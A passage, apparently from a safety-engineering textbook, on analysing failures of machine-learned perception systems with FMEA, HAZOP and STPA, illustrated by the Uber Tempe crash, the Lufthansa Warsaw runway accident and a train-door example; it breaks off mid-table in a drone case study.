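A classifier with ten classes has 90 possible confusions, and inventing three scores for each would be tedious. In 2019, Rick Salay and co-authors proposed a more systematic approach called classification failure mode effects analysis. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models, and Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) notes that the method's developers tried it in an automated driving case study.

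In Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, the analyst starts with a hierarchy of classes. For example, "pedestrian" and "cyclist" both belong to "foreground", everything else is "background", and "any" covers all of them. A model that cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist can output "foreground", which is less precise but still true. Czarnecki calls this under-classification and separates it from misclassification.

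The analyst then goes through the possible pairs of true and predicted class, using a confusion matrix to help make sure that none is missing. This is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. For each pair, the analyst asks how the wrong class would change the car's behaviour under its driving policy, meaning its rules for responding to what it perceives. The analyst then assesses the added risk and the lost progress separately.

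The pairs below come from Czarnecki, but the policy and the ratings are invented. Suppose the car slows for pedestrians and prepares to stop. It expects cyclists to continue along the road and leaves them extra room. It keeps its speed for background, and for "foreground" it takes all the precautions for both pedestrians and cyclists.

| True class → prediction | What the car does | Added risk | Lost progress |
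|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian → foreground | Slows, prepares to stop, leaves extra room | None | Small |
| Pedestrian → cyclist | Leaves extra room, expects movement along the road | High if the pedestrian crosses | None |
| Pedestrian → background | Keeps its speed | High | None |
| Statue → foreground | Slows, prepares to stop, leaves extra room | Small, from traffic behind | Moderate |
| Mannequin → pedestrian | Slows and prepares to stop | Small, from traffic behind | Moderate |

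Keeping risk and progress separate avoids the tie between the missed and phantom passengers, because deaths and delays don't have to be combined in one score. Gao and colleagues also use FMEA to rank confusions, such as a car reading a 60 km/h limit as 120, but their three severity levels don't cover effects such as unnecessary slowness.

The hierarchy can also show where precision matters. In an example from Czarnecki, a car has to decide whether something is blocking its lane and, if so, whether it is a stationary obstacle or a vehicle that the car can follow. The permitted error is one in a billion for the first distinction and one in ten thousand for the second, which applies only 90 percent of the time. If the car is sure that something is there but not what it is, it can treat the object as stationary and stop. This only helps if some action is safe in every remaining possibility.

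A confusion matrix has one cell for a pedestrian mistaken for a cyclist and another for a pedestrian mistaken for background, but none for a pedestrian whose label keeps changing. This weakness matters in the next example.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

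| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between "vehicle" and "other" | Alternating between the lane to the car's left and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
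| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The labels caused harm by affecting the software's path predictions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. It instead treated the object as stationary or assumed the usual motion for its new class, such as continuing along the lane for vehicles and bicycles. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road throughout, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that showed this.

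The system planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before the impact. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be in the car's path and that steering would no longer work. It still didn't brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. Uber had added the delay because of false alarms, to give the system time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the software calculated that even the hardest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision, so it only began to slow the car gently and sounded an alarm, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

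The operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. Volvo, the manufacturer, had fitted its own automatic braking system, but Uber's design switched it off while the car was driving itself.

A rough calculation compares the effects of the label changes and the delay. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. If the car had started braking that hard 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39. If it had done so 2.5 seconds before, it would have stopped after about 29 metres, and it had nearly 50. Removing the delay might have saved her life, but the system needed an earlier, better forecast to avoid hitting her.

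How much of this would an ordinary forward table have contained?

| Link | In a forward table? |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian labelled as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" | Yes, as ordinary confusions between classes |
| Label keeps changing | Only if the analyst included errors over time |
| New label discards the earlier positions | Yes, as an effect, if the analyst traced the label into the forecasting software |
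| System makes no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk | Probably not, because no component failed |
| One-second delay before braking | Yes, but probably as a remedy for phantom obstacles |
| Operator looks away | Only as a safeguard, "operator takes over" |
| Volvo's braking system switched off | Only if the analyst checked which safeguards were active |

The delay is the most instructive link because it resembles the override at the train door. Pausing before braking is a reasonable remedy for a phantom obstacle because it prevents sudden stops, but it makes a correctly detected obstacle more dangerous. An analyst who had added the delay to the phantom obstacle's row would have had to recheck every row in which the car needed to brake.

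An analysis that considered each error alone would have accepted "operator takes over" as a sufficient safeguard in nearly every row, but one inattentive operator leaves all of those rows without a safeguard. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

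### What a remedy changes

A remedy can make an error easier to catch, change what the system does next, or limit the harm. It may also improve or worsen other rows.

A second sensor, such as a light barrier across the train doorway, can detect a passenger the camera missed before the door touches them. With the invented scores from earlier, this might lower the difficulty of detecting a missed person from 5 to 2, and the risk priority number from 100 to 40. But if either device can keep the door open, both can produce phantom passengers. If this raised the occurrence score for phantom passengers from 5 to 6, their risk priority number would rise from 100 to 120. The barrier also needs rows for its own failures, and it helps only if it fails for different reasons from the camera.

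A safe default changes a failure's effect on the train. If the door stays open whenever no fresh answer arrives, a frozen output causes a delay instead of trapping a passenger. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends the same default for when the software that reads the pressure sensor crashes. The default doesn't change the row for an ordinary missed person, because a fresh but wrong answer still arrives. A moving train needs a different default from a door. If its lidar fails, the train might continue on its cameras, but more slowly and keeping a greater distance from possible obstacles.

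Making an action reversible can reduce the harm an error causes. A door that reopens on contact may leave a passenger with only a bruise, if the train hasn't moved off. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the milder example of a thermostat, whose wrong setting a user can correct. Its other running example, a model that suggests replies to emails, shows how a design can keep errors reversible. The user can delete an offensive suggestion, but could only apologise if the system had sent it automatically.

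A human check is easy to write into a table as a remedy, but hard to assess. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests that a train could ask an operator for help when an obstacle on the track hasn't moved within twenty seconds. The operator then has a specific question to answer while the train is standing still. Frequent prompts are less useful because people start to dismiss them without looking. Time matters too. At Tempe, the alarm left the operator 0.2 seconds, too little for anyone to react. An entry for a human check should therefore include what the person will see, how often they will be asked and how long they will have to act.

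## How do scenes, sensors and training data cause wrong predictions?

The FMEA table for the train door left out the usual column for the causes of each failure. Molloy and McDermid also leave causes until late in their method for analysing perception systems. Their analysts first record the deviation, the hazard and the consequences, then ask what malfunction could be responsible. This order saves work because a team only has to look for causes where an error matters. Once the railway knows that a passenger can be trapped if the camera model misses them, it can ask which scenes make the model miss people and test it on those scenes.

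### Causes in a list of failure modes

A failure mode is easily confused with its cause. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of attack on machine-learned models and six kinds of unintended failure, to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. Ganesh Pai (2019) responded on the System Safety mailing list, in *Failure Modes in ML*, that many of the entries were failure modes of machine-learned components, but that others were failures of their development process and so potential causes. He asked whether it was common to combine the two.

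Pai named no entries, but "incomplete testing" clearly describes the process, since a model that nobody tested in fog may still work in fog. Suppose the camera model misses a passenger on a foggy morning. Three entries would fit: "distributional shifts" if the training images came from clear days, "common corruption" because fog degrades the image, and "incomplete testing". In an FMEA, this would be one failure mode, "person present, not detected", with three possible causes.

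Sorting by cause suits security staff who respond to attacks, because their response depends on what the attacker did. It works poorly for a forward analysis, because the missed passenger would appear in several rows and some entries, such as stealing a copy of the model, involve no wrong prediction.

### A checklist of difficult scenes

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied HAZOP to computer vision (CV), software that extracts information from images, and looked for causes of error in the scene and the camera. They call anything that makes a scene difficult for such software a "visual hazard", and compare it to an optical illusion. A visual hazard such as glare on a lens can cause a wrong prediction, but it isn't a hazard in the sense used so far, because it endangers nobody until a system acts on the image.

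A HAZOP needs a description of the system, so Zendel and colleagues described the path that information takes. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, strikes an object and reaches an observer, which is the camera. An algorithm then processes the camera's data. Information can get lost at any of these five "locations". The team added a location for the way several objects affect each other and split the observer into two, one for its optics and mechanics and one for its electronics, which made seven.

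Each location has parameters. For the medium, these are its transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties and the particles in it. The analysts combined every parameter with 17 guide words, seven standard ones and ten added for space and time, such as CLOSE/REMOTE and FASTER/SLOWER. The 52 parameters gave 884 combinations. At least three analysts covered each location, and they compared their results afterwards. They could make no sense of some combinations but found several meanings for others, so after a year's work the list had 947 entries.

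The first four columns below come from the paper, and the last applies each entry to the train door.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Visual hazard | At the train door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | MORE | Light is stronger than expected | Overexposed objects | Low sun washes out a passenger in the doorway |
| Object, texture | NO | Object has no texture | Software can't match points between two images | A plain coat blends into a plain door |
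| Objects, reflectance | CLOSE | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | Software takes the mirrored scene for real | A reflection in the door glass looks like a passenger |
| Observer's optics, aperture | WHERE ELSE | Reflections between lenses project the aperture's outline | Software takes the outline for an object | A bright spot from a station lamp looks like a passenger |
| Observer's electronics, exposure | LESS | Exposure is too short | Details disappear in the dark | A passenger in dark clothes disappears |

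The list can show what a set of test images leaves out. Zendel and colleagues tried this on stereo vision, which works out distances from how far each point shifts between the images from two cameras. Six experts judged 552 of the 947 entries irrelevant to the task and couldn't decide on another 106 from the test data alone. They then looked for the remaining 289 in three popular datasets.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Visual hazards found | Share of the 289 |
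|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Testing only on KITTI would have covered about a quarter of the relevant visual hazards. Most of the hazards found involved too much or too little light, objects with little texture, or objects hidden behind others. All three datasets lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and combined light sources. The checklist describes what a test image for each missing hazard should contain.

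The experts also outlined the areas where they saw visual hazards, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on the images. The error rate in the outlined areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, depending on the algorithm and dataset. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference.

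The results for KITTI varied most, partly because its creators measured the true distances with a laser scanner. Reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials also interfere with laser measurements. The scanner supplied a true distance for 46 percent of the pixels overall but only 37 percent of those in the outlined areas, so the researchers could check a smaller share of the algorithms' estimates in the areas where they expected the most errors.

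I read the experiment as evidence that experts with the checklist can point to difficult areas. It doesn't show how much the checklist contributed, because no group of experts tried to find such areas without it. The error ratios are also outdated, because people had programmed all six algorithms by hand, and neural networks may struggle with different scenes. The checklist entries have aged better, since they describe conditions that still occur as they did in 2015, such as a low sun, but someone has to measure which of them still cause errors.

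Zendel and Murschitz later helped to create WildDash (2018), a collection of difficult driving images for networks that assign a class to every pixel. *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* (2018) describes WildDash as having 70 validation images and 156 test images in ten groups, including blur, lens distortion and interference from the windscreen. According to *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022), WildDash measures how much each visual hazard worsens the predictions. This is more useful to an analyst than a count of the hazards, because a network may predict well on blurred images but badly on underexposed ones. Some test images don't show a road. On these, a network can also score by marking pixels as "void" instead of assigning them a class.

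### Faults in the sensor

Molloy and McDermid's method lists dead, degraded and malfunctioning sensors separately from the case where the rest of the system doesn't recognise that a sensor has failed. For the train door, a failed sensor and an unrecognised failure need different remedies. If the camera fails and sends black images, a model that can only output "someone" or "nobody" will still output one of them. A simple check for black images could keep the door open, though it wouldn't repair the camera.

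Checks for impossible values take little effort, but designers sometimes forget them. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths, at least partly because it didn't respond to such values. They also report that cameras now rarely fail completely, but that manufacturers control intermittent failures and processing errors less well.

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, carried out an FMEA of a vehicle's camera. For the lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, they recorded whether each failure would produce an altered image or no image. They had no reliable data for scoring the risks, so they measured the effects instead. They simulated 130 variants of the failures on street images from KITTI and ran six detectors, four single-camera and two stereo, on the altered images.

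The measure was average precision in detecting cars, which combines how many of the cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A perfect detector scores 100 percent. For each failure, the table gives the score of the one-camera detector that lost the most under that failure's worst variant.

| Failure | Score with clean images | Score with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 500 dead pixels | 88% | 84% |
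| Dirt on the lens | 86% | 74% |
| Scratched lens | 88% | 60% |
| Flare from the sun or a lamp | 89% | 57% |
| Raindrops on the lens | 88% | 21% |
| Colour fringes left uncorrected, with blur | 87% | 1% |

Most patterns of dirt and scratches did little harm, so the worst cases in the table are exceptions. Ice or condensation that covered much of the image severely lowered the scores of all six detectors. When the colour filter failed, the scores of all four one-camera detectors fell below 10 percent. How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how well detectors score on it. At one level of blur, people could still make out the vehicles, but no detector scored above 60 percent.

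A second camera helped against some failures. With flare in only one of the two cameras, the paired detectors lost at most 13 points, but a large change of brightness in one camera affected them severely. With the mildest colour fringes, one paired detector's score for finding cars in the image fell only from 90 percent to 80, but its score for locating them in space fell from 58 percent to 2. An engineer who looked only at the first score would think the failure fairly harmless, even though the car would rely on those locations to steer.

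Ceccarelli and Secci then tested 17 of the failures on a simulated car that drove itself with a single camera. It made 150 trips with clean images and 150 with each failure, 2,700 in all. The car collided four times on the trips with clean images and five times on the trips with one dead pixel. Severe blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens were among the worst failures. Most collisions happened while the car was turning, because a damaged image often still showed the vehicle ahead but not enough of the road to plan a curve.

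Even with a black image, some trips on straight roads succeeded because the car drove blindly ahead and happened to meet nothing. Judging safety by the success rate would count those trips as safe. In an FMEA of this car, "black image" would need a severe rating however many trips succeeded.

The percentages depend heavily on which pictures of ice, rain or dirt the researchers laid over the images, and on the detectors tested, which are now several years old. The study also didn't measure how often each failure happens, so its results could support the severity score in an FMEA but not the occurrence score.

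Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify camera, lidar and radar faults by origin as hardware, environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. Their free software can add 94 types of fault to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) at four levels of severity. It can also make a fault last for a set number of consecutive frames and label every altered frame, so a tester can tell a brief flicker from a long failure. The paper shows what the faults look like but doesn't measure how detectors respond to them.

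Possenti and colleagues point out that public datasets of difficult driving conditions contain mostly bad weather and few hardware, calibration or software faults. They also warn that combining several sensors can mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. A train could then run for weeks on the pressure sensor alone while everyone believes the camera works.

### Triggering conditions

A prediction can be wrong even when nothing is broken, for example when a camera faces low sun or a model has never learned what an umbrella looks like. Car engineers describe such cases with two terms from ISO 21448, a standard that a later section covers. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the design or specification that exists even when every part works as intended. A triggering condition is a circumstance in operation that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. In their own list,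 Possenti and colleagues class broken hardware, bad calibration and software errors as faults in the strict sense, and rain and glare as triggering conditions.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) works through a case in which a car passes a row of parked vehicles:

- The specification doesn't mention areas that the car's sensors can't see into, or that pedestrians may be there.
- As a result, the car can't correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. This is the functional insufficiency.
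- A pedestrian is standing in one of the hidden areas. This is the triggering condition.
- The pedestrian steps out, and the car may hit them.

The last step depends on the car's speed. In an invented example, the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car travels almost 7 metres before it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. At 30 km/h, it stops after about 9 metres.

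A better detector wouldn't help here, because there is nothing to detect until the pedestrian steps out. The paper's remedies are to include hidden areas in the car's picture of its surroundings and to specify how the car should behave near them, which could mean driving more slowly. An engineer who only reviewed the detector's errors would probably miss this case, because the detector makes no error in it.

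*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) turns the idea into a test for simulators. The engineer writes a safety rule as a quantity that must not fall below zero, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus a required minimum. If the quantity is negative at any moment of a simulated trip, the scenario counts as a triggering condition. The scenario with the hidden pedestrian counts as one at 50 km/h but might not for the same car at 30 km/h. The test applies to a whole scenario, so an engineer still has to vary the light, the van and the pedestrian one at a time to find out which of them made the quantity negative.

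Analysts can also start from the dangerous action. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a study that used STPA to identify a lane-keeping system's hazardous control actions and examine insufficiencies under various triggering conditions. This limits the search to circumstances that could affect steering, a much shorter list than the 947 visual hazards.

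Once a team has identified a triggering condition, it needs to know whether its earlier test results still hold under that condition. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied this for models that detect cars in lidar data and discard detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. They chose a threshold that kept the share of wrong detections within a limit in one condition, then applied it in another, for example going from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain.

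When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings, they had too few to show that any threshold met its limit or that any broke it. When they treated every frame as separate evidence, some thresholds clearly broke the limit at far distance and in rain. But frames from one drive are much alike, and a hundred images of the same wet street provide little more evidence about rain than one does.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how much data they would have needed. Suppose an engineer wants to be 95 percent sure that at most one recording in a hundred contains a wrong detection. If the true share were one in a hundred, the chance of finding no wrong detection in 299 independent recordings would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent. The engineer therefore needs at least 299 recordings in rain without a wrong detection, and as many again in fog.

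Patel and Jung also found that a threshold can meet its limit by discarding correct detections along with wrong ones. A frame in which the system discards every detection counts as perfect because it contains no wrong ones. The thresholds that did stay within the limit in a new condition had rejected most of the correct detections of cars, so the planning software never received them.

### Errors in the making of a model

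Some causes are in the model before anyone installs it. Qi and colleagues applied guide words to data collection and labelling, as described earlier. Torc's ML FMEA covers the whole machine-learning process and suggests a remedy for each problem. Five of its six authors work at Torc, which develops driverless trucks, so they have a practical interest in a method that safety assessors will accept. The sixth works for the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

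The paper applies process FMEA, which car makers use to find out what can go wrong at each step on a production line, to eleven steps in the development and use of a model. A team requests data, collects it, imports it, validates it and preprocesses it. It then trains the model, tunes it, analyses it, deploys it, validates it on new data and studies feedback from its use. Following this order literally on a railway would be a safety concern, because the model would be deployed before it was validated on new data. According to another part of the paper, however, a model must meet performance thresholds before deployment.

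Two of the sample rows concern preprocessing, which means cleaning the data and converting it into a form suitable for training.

| Guide word | Failure mode of the step | Cause | Recommended practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISSING | Insufficient preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standard procedures for cleaning data |
| INCORRECT | Insufficient preprocessing | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automated creation of input features |

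As an example of the first row, suppose the railway stores a temperature with every training image, and an engineer deletes all images without one. If the thermometers fail mainly in frost, the remaining images will show few passengers in thick winter coats. A standard procedure could prevent this if it includes checking which images would be deleted.

For the second row, suppose the training software converts brightness to a scale from 0 to 1, while the software on the train leaves it on a scale from 0 to 255. Almost every image on the train will have far higher brightness values than the training images. The recommended practice, automation, seems a poor match for this cause because it would apply the wrong scale as reliably as the right one. Running the same image through both versions of the software and comparing the results would reveal the mistake.

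The ML FMEA also has Pai's problem. The main text calls poor handling of missing values a "potential failure", while the template lists it as a cause. Either can be correct, because a failure in one step of the process causes errors in the finished model. The inconsistency is harmless as long as each row states whether it describes the process, the model or the train.

Sensor faults can also enter through the training data. If the railway collected all its images through a dirty lens, the model may work worse once the lens is clean. Torc recommends comparing sensor readings with earlier ones to detect dirt, and cross-checking different sensors to detect poor alignment. It also advises against letting a model keep learning in service, because nobody would have tested what it learned.

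The paper that introduced the method does not apply it to a real model and leaves examples to a later paper. Its template lists failure modes, causes and recommended practices, but each team has to add the scores and the effect on the larger system. "Insufficient preprocessing" has no severity of its own, so the team can't rank that row until it has traced the problem to a wrong prediction and then to the effect on the train. For the deleted frost images, the effect would be "person present, not detected" on cold mornings, and the team could check for it by measuring how many passengers the model misses in winter images alone.

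## What does the analysis assume about actuators, people and surroundings?

The FMEA table for the train door lists the pressure sensor as the safeguard for a passenger the model has missed. This safeguard works only if the door motor reverses when the software tells it to and nobody has switched the sensor off. Both conditions depend on things outside the software, so testing the software alone would not show whether they are true.

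### The world and the machine

The software researcher Michael Jackson separates the machine, meaning the computer and software that engineers build, from the world in which it must work. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, illustrate this with a zoo turnstile. The zoo's requirement that nobody enter without paying concerns visitors and money. The software cannot detect a visitor entering, but it receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave call these events shared phenomena because they belong to both the world and the machine.

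A specification may mention only shared phenomena, and may demand only actions that the software controls. For example, it could require the software to keep the barrier locked unless there have been more coins than pushes, but not to make visitors insert coins. Meeting this specification keeps out people who haven't paid only if nobody can push through a locked barrier and each push lets in only one visitor. If two children squeeze through on one push, one gets in without paying even though the software met its specification.

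Machine Learning in Production's *Gathering Requirements*, a set of slides from the Carnegie Mellon course, puts the relationship into a formula:

ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

REQ is the requirement, SPEC the specification, and ASM the environmental assumptions, which are statements about the world outside the software. The sign ∧ means "and". The sign ⊨ means "entails", so REQ must be true in every situation in which ASM and SPEC are both true. One of the requirements in *Planning for Mistakes* is that the train shall not trap people between the doors. With invented times, the part of the design that relies on the pressure sensor might look like this:

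| Part of the formula | At the train door |
|---|---|
| REQ | The door never holds a passenger for more than one second. |
| SPEC | The software sends "open" within 0.1 seconds of receiving the pressure signal. |
| ASM, sensor | The signal arrives within 0.2 seconds of the door pressing on a person. |
| ASM, motor | The door releases the person within 0.5 seconds of the "open" command. |

The times add up to 0.8 seconds, so the requirement follows. If cold grease slows the motor to 0.9 seconds, the total is 1.2 seconds and the requirement fails, even though the software still meets its specification.

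This calculation doesn't include the camera model, so the requirement holds even when the model misses someone. Without the pressure sensor, the engineers would have to add the statement "the model detects everyone in the doorway", which they know is sometimes false. The specification in the slides' lane-keeping example includes a similar statement, that the detector accurately identifies lane markings. This could equally be an assumption, but either way the analyst has to write it down and ask what happens when it is false.

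A specification also divides the work. According to *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), it should give programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra went further and argued that a formal specification could and should separate software from the world around it. Programmers could then prove a door program correct without studying trains, but the proof would not cover the grease. *Engineering and Software Engineering* disagrees with Dijkstra, citing a radiotherapy system whose developers have to consider how staff position and restrain patients.

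### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger. The facts below come from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

Besides wheel brakes, the aircraft had spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft. Both can be dangerous if they deploy in flight, so the software had to check whether the aircraft was on the ground. It used the shock absorbers in the two main landing gears, each of which counted as compressed only under a load of at least 6,300 kg.

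| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | Both shock absorbers compressed, or the wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both sides turning faster than 80 percent of a reference speed |

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked slightly to the right against the crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left one touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers then deployed, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft ran off the runway at 72 knots.

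For the reversers, the requirement might be that they are available exactly when the aircraft is on the ground. The specification made them available exactly when both shock absorbers were compressed. The assumption that joins the two contains two claims:

- If both shock absorbers are compressed, the aircraft is on the ground.
- If the aircraft is on the ground, both shock absorbers are compressed.

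In Warsaw, the second claim was false for nine seconds. An analyst worried mainly about reversers deploying in flight might have checked only the first claim.

The Machine Learning in Production slides use the same accident as an example, but they say that fast-turning wheels could also unlock the reversers and that the wet runway kept the wheels from turning. In the Main Commission's description, wheel speed was an alternative condition only for the spoilers, so better grip would not have unlocked the reversers.

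The aircraft covered 755 metres of runway in those nine seconds, then slowed at an average of about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate, braking from the first contact, at 170 knots, would have taken about 1,820 metres of the 2,030 available. The aircraft might therefore have stopped in time, but the margin is small, and the water could have reduced its grip at the higher speed.

The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, since they could still have broken off the landing and tried again. It found that the aircraft's design had also limited what they could do, because they could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. It recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override. An FMEA would need a separate row for the override, covering the case where a pilot uses it in the air.

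### Write down each assumption, then negate it

The slides describe a procedure for finding assumptions. Engineers list the parts of the world and the machine, state the requirement, and identify the interface between the world and the machine. They then write down the assumptions and a specification, check whether these together entail the requirement, and start again if they don't.

In a forward analysis, the analyst can do this for each row of the FMEA. An actuator has to act, in time and with enough force. The people the design relies on have to be watching, understand what they see and be able to intervene. The surroundings include the light, the traffic and what other people do. The analyst writes down what the row assumes about each, negates it and traces the result. Here is the row "person present, not detected":

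| Assumption | Negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The motor reverses on "open" | The motor has jammed | The passenger is stuck until someone releases the door by hand |
| It reverses within half a second | Cold grease slows it down | The door holds the passenger for too long |
| It can open the door against a crowd | People are leaning on the door | The door stays shut although the software has sent "open" |
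| The operator is watching | The operator is busy with another station | Nobody notices the trapped passenger |
| The operator understands the alarm | The operator takes it for a phantom passenger | The operator may override the sensor |
| The operator can stop the train | The command arrives too late | The train drags the passenger along |
| The doorway is well lit | A lamp has failed | The model misses the passenger, and the operator can't see them either |
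| The platform is not crowded | People push from behind | The passenger can't step back |
| Passengers move away from a closing door | Someone holds on to a trapped bag | The door may close again on their arm |

The failed lamp matters because it disables the model and the operator at once. The procedure could produce endless assumptions, but the analyst can drop any that would not change the harm if they were false.

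The FMEA of the door also assumed that the train cannot leave with a door open. If a switch reports the door as closed whenever the gap is less than 2 cm, the door can close on a backpack strap that is 5 mm thick and too soft to trip the pressure sensor. The train then leaves with the strap in the door and its owner on the platform. Both sensors worked correctly, but the mistake was to treat "gap smaller than 2 cm" as "nothing in the door", much as the software in Warsaw treated an uncompressed shock absorber as a sign that the aircraft had not landed.

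People can also make an assumption false on purpose. The slides quote a news report about a Tesla in which police reportedly found a steering wheel weight, which drivers use to make the car register hands on the wheel. The slides also give an example in which IBM's Watson recommended medical treatments that were not available where the patients lived. A doctor checking such a recommendation against a textbook might find nothing wrong with it.

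### STPA as a checklist

STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions, is a more systematic way to find assumptions. It models a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives a command, an actuator carries it out, the controlled process changes, and sensors measure the change and send the result to the controller. At the train door, the controller is the door software, the actuator is the motor, and the process is the door with the people around it.

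The controller acts on its picture of the process, which may be wrong. In Warsaw, the software and the crew were both controllers, and their pictures differed. The software treated the aircraft as not yet landed, while the first contact had given the crew the false impression that both landing gears were on the ground.

The analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe in four ways. For the command "open", this might give:

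| Kind of unsafe control action | At the train door | Assumption to check |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The door presses on a passenger and the software sends nothing | The sensor notices thin and soft objects |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The software sends "open" between stations | Only contact with a person or object trips the sensor, never vibration |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | "Open" arrives before the train has stopped | The software's speed reading is up to date |
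| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The door opens a few centimetres and closes again | The passenger can get clear in that time |

The operator is also a controller, so the analyst should ask the same questions about the override. For example, the override would be "applied too long" if an operator bypassed the sensors because of a phantom passenger and forgot to switch them back on.

Supporters of STPA argue that FMEA overlooks accidents in which nothing fails. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) explains that STPA attributes accidents to inadequate control of the system instead of a chain of component failures. The Warsaw accident supports the argument. The Main Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable. An FMEA of the shock absorber sensors would have listed false signals, but the sensors in Warsaw gave a correct signal.

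However, an analyst could have defined the component's function as detecting a landing. "On the ground, landing not detected" would then have been an ordinary failure mode, and tracing its effects would have led to the late braking. FMEA can therefore find some accidents of this kind if the analyst compares a component's output with the state of the world, not just the state of the sensor. Nothing in FMEA prompts the analyst to make this comparison, whereas STPA's questions about commands do.

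STPA can identify "close while someone is in the doorway" as unsafe, but it has no list of the ways a camera model can be wrong, so many engineers treat STPA and forward analysis as complementary. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes a German automated-vehicle project in which safety engineers worked down from hazards to what the vehicle needed to monitor, while specialists in each function worked up from possible failures. Each group found its own direction easier to follow. The paper suggests FMEA, HAZOP or STPA for working up from failures. It reports the project's experience and doesn't measure what either approach missed.

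### STPA for a drone that learned by trial and reward

STPA normally requires the analyst to identify individual commands and the reasons for them. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The model may turn sensor readings directly into motor commands, with no separate part for detecting obstacles or planning a route. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into phases, test the trained model on each one, and add disturbances to find when it acts unsafely. Engineers then use the results to set operating limits or change the training.

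Their example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The researchers divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. They tested the drone with a single tree at different wind speeds:

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
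| 2.25 | 100% |
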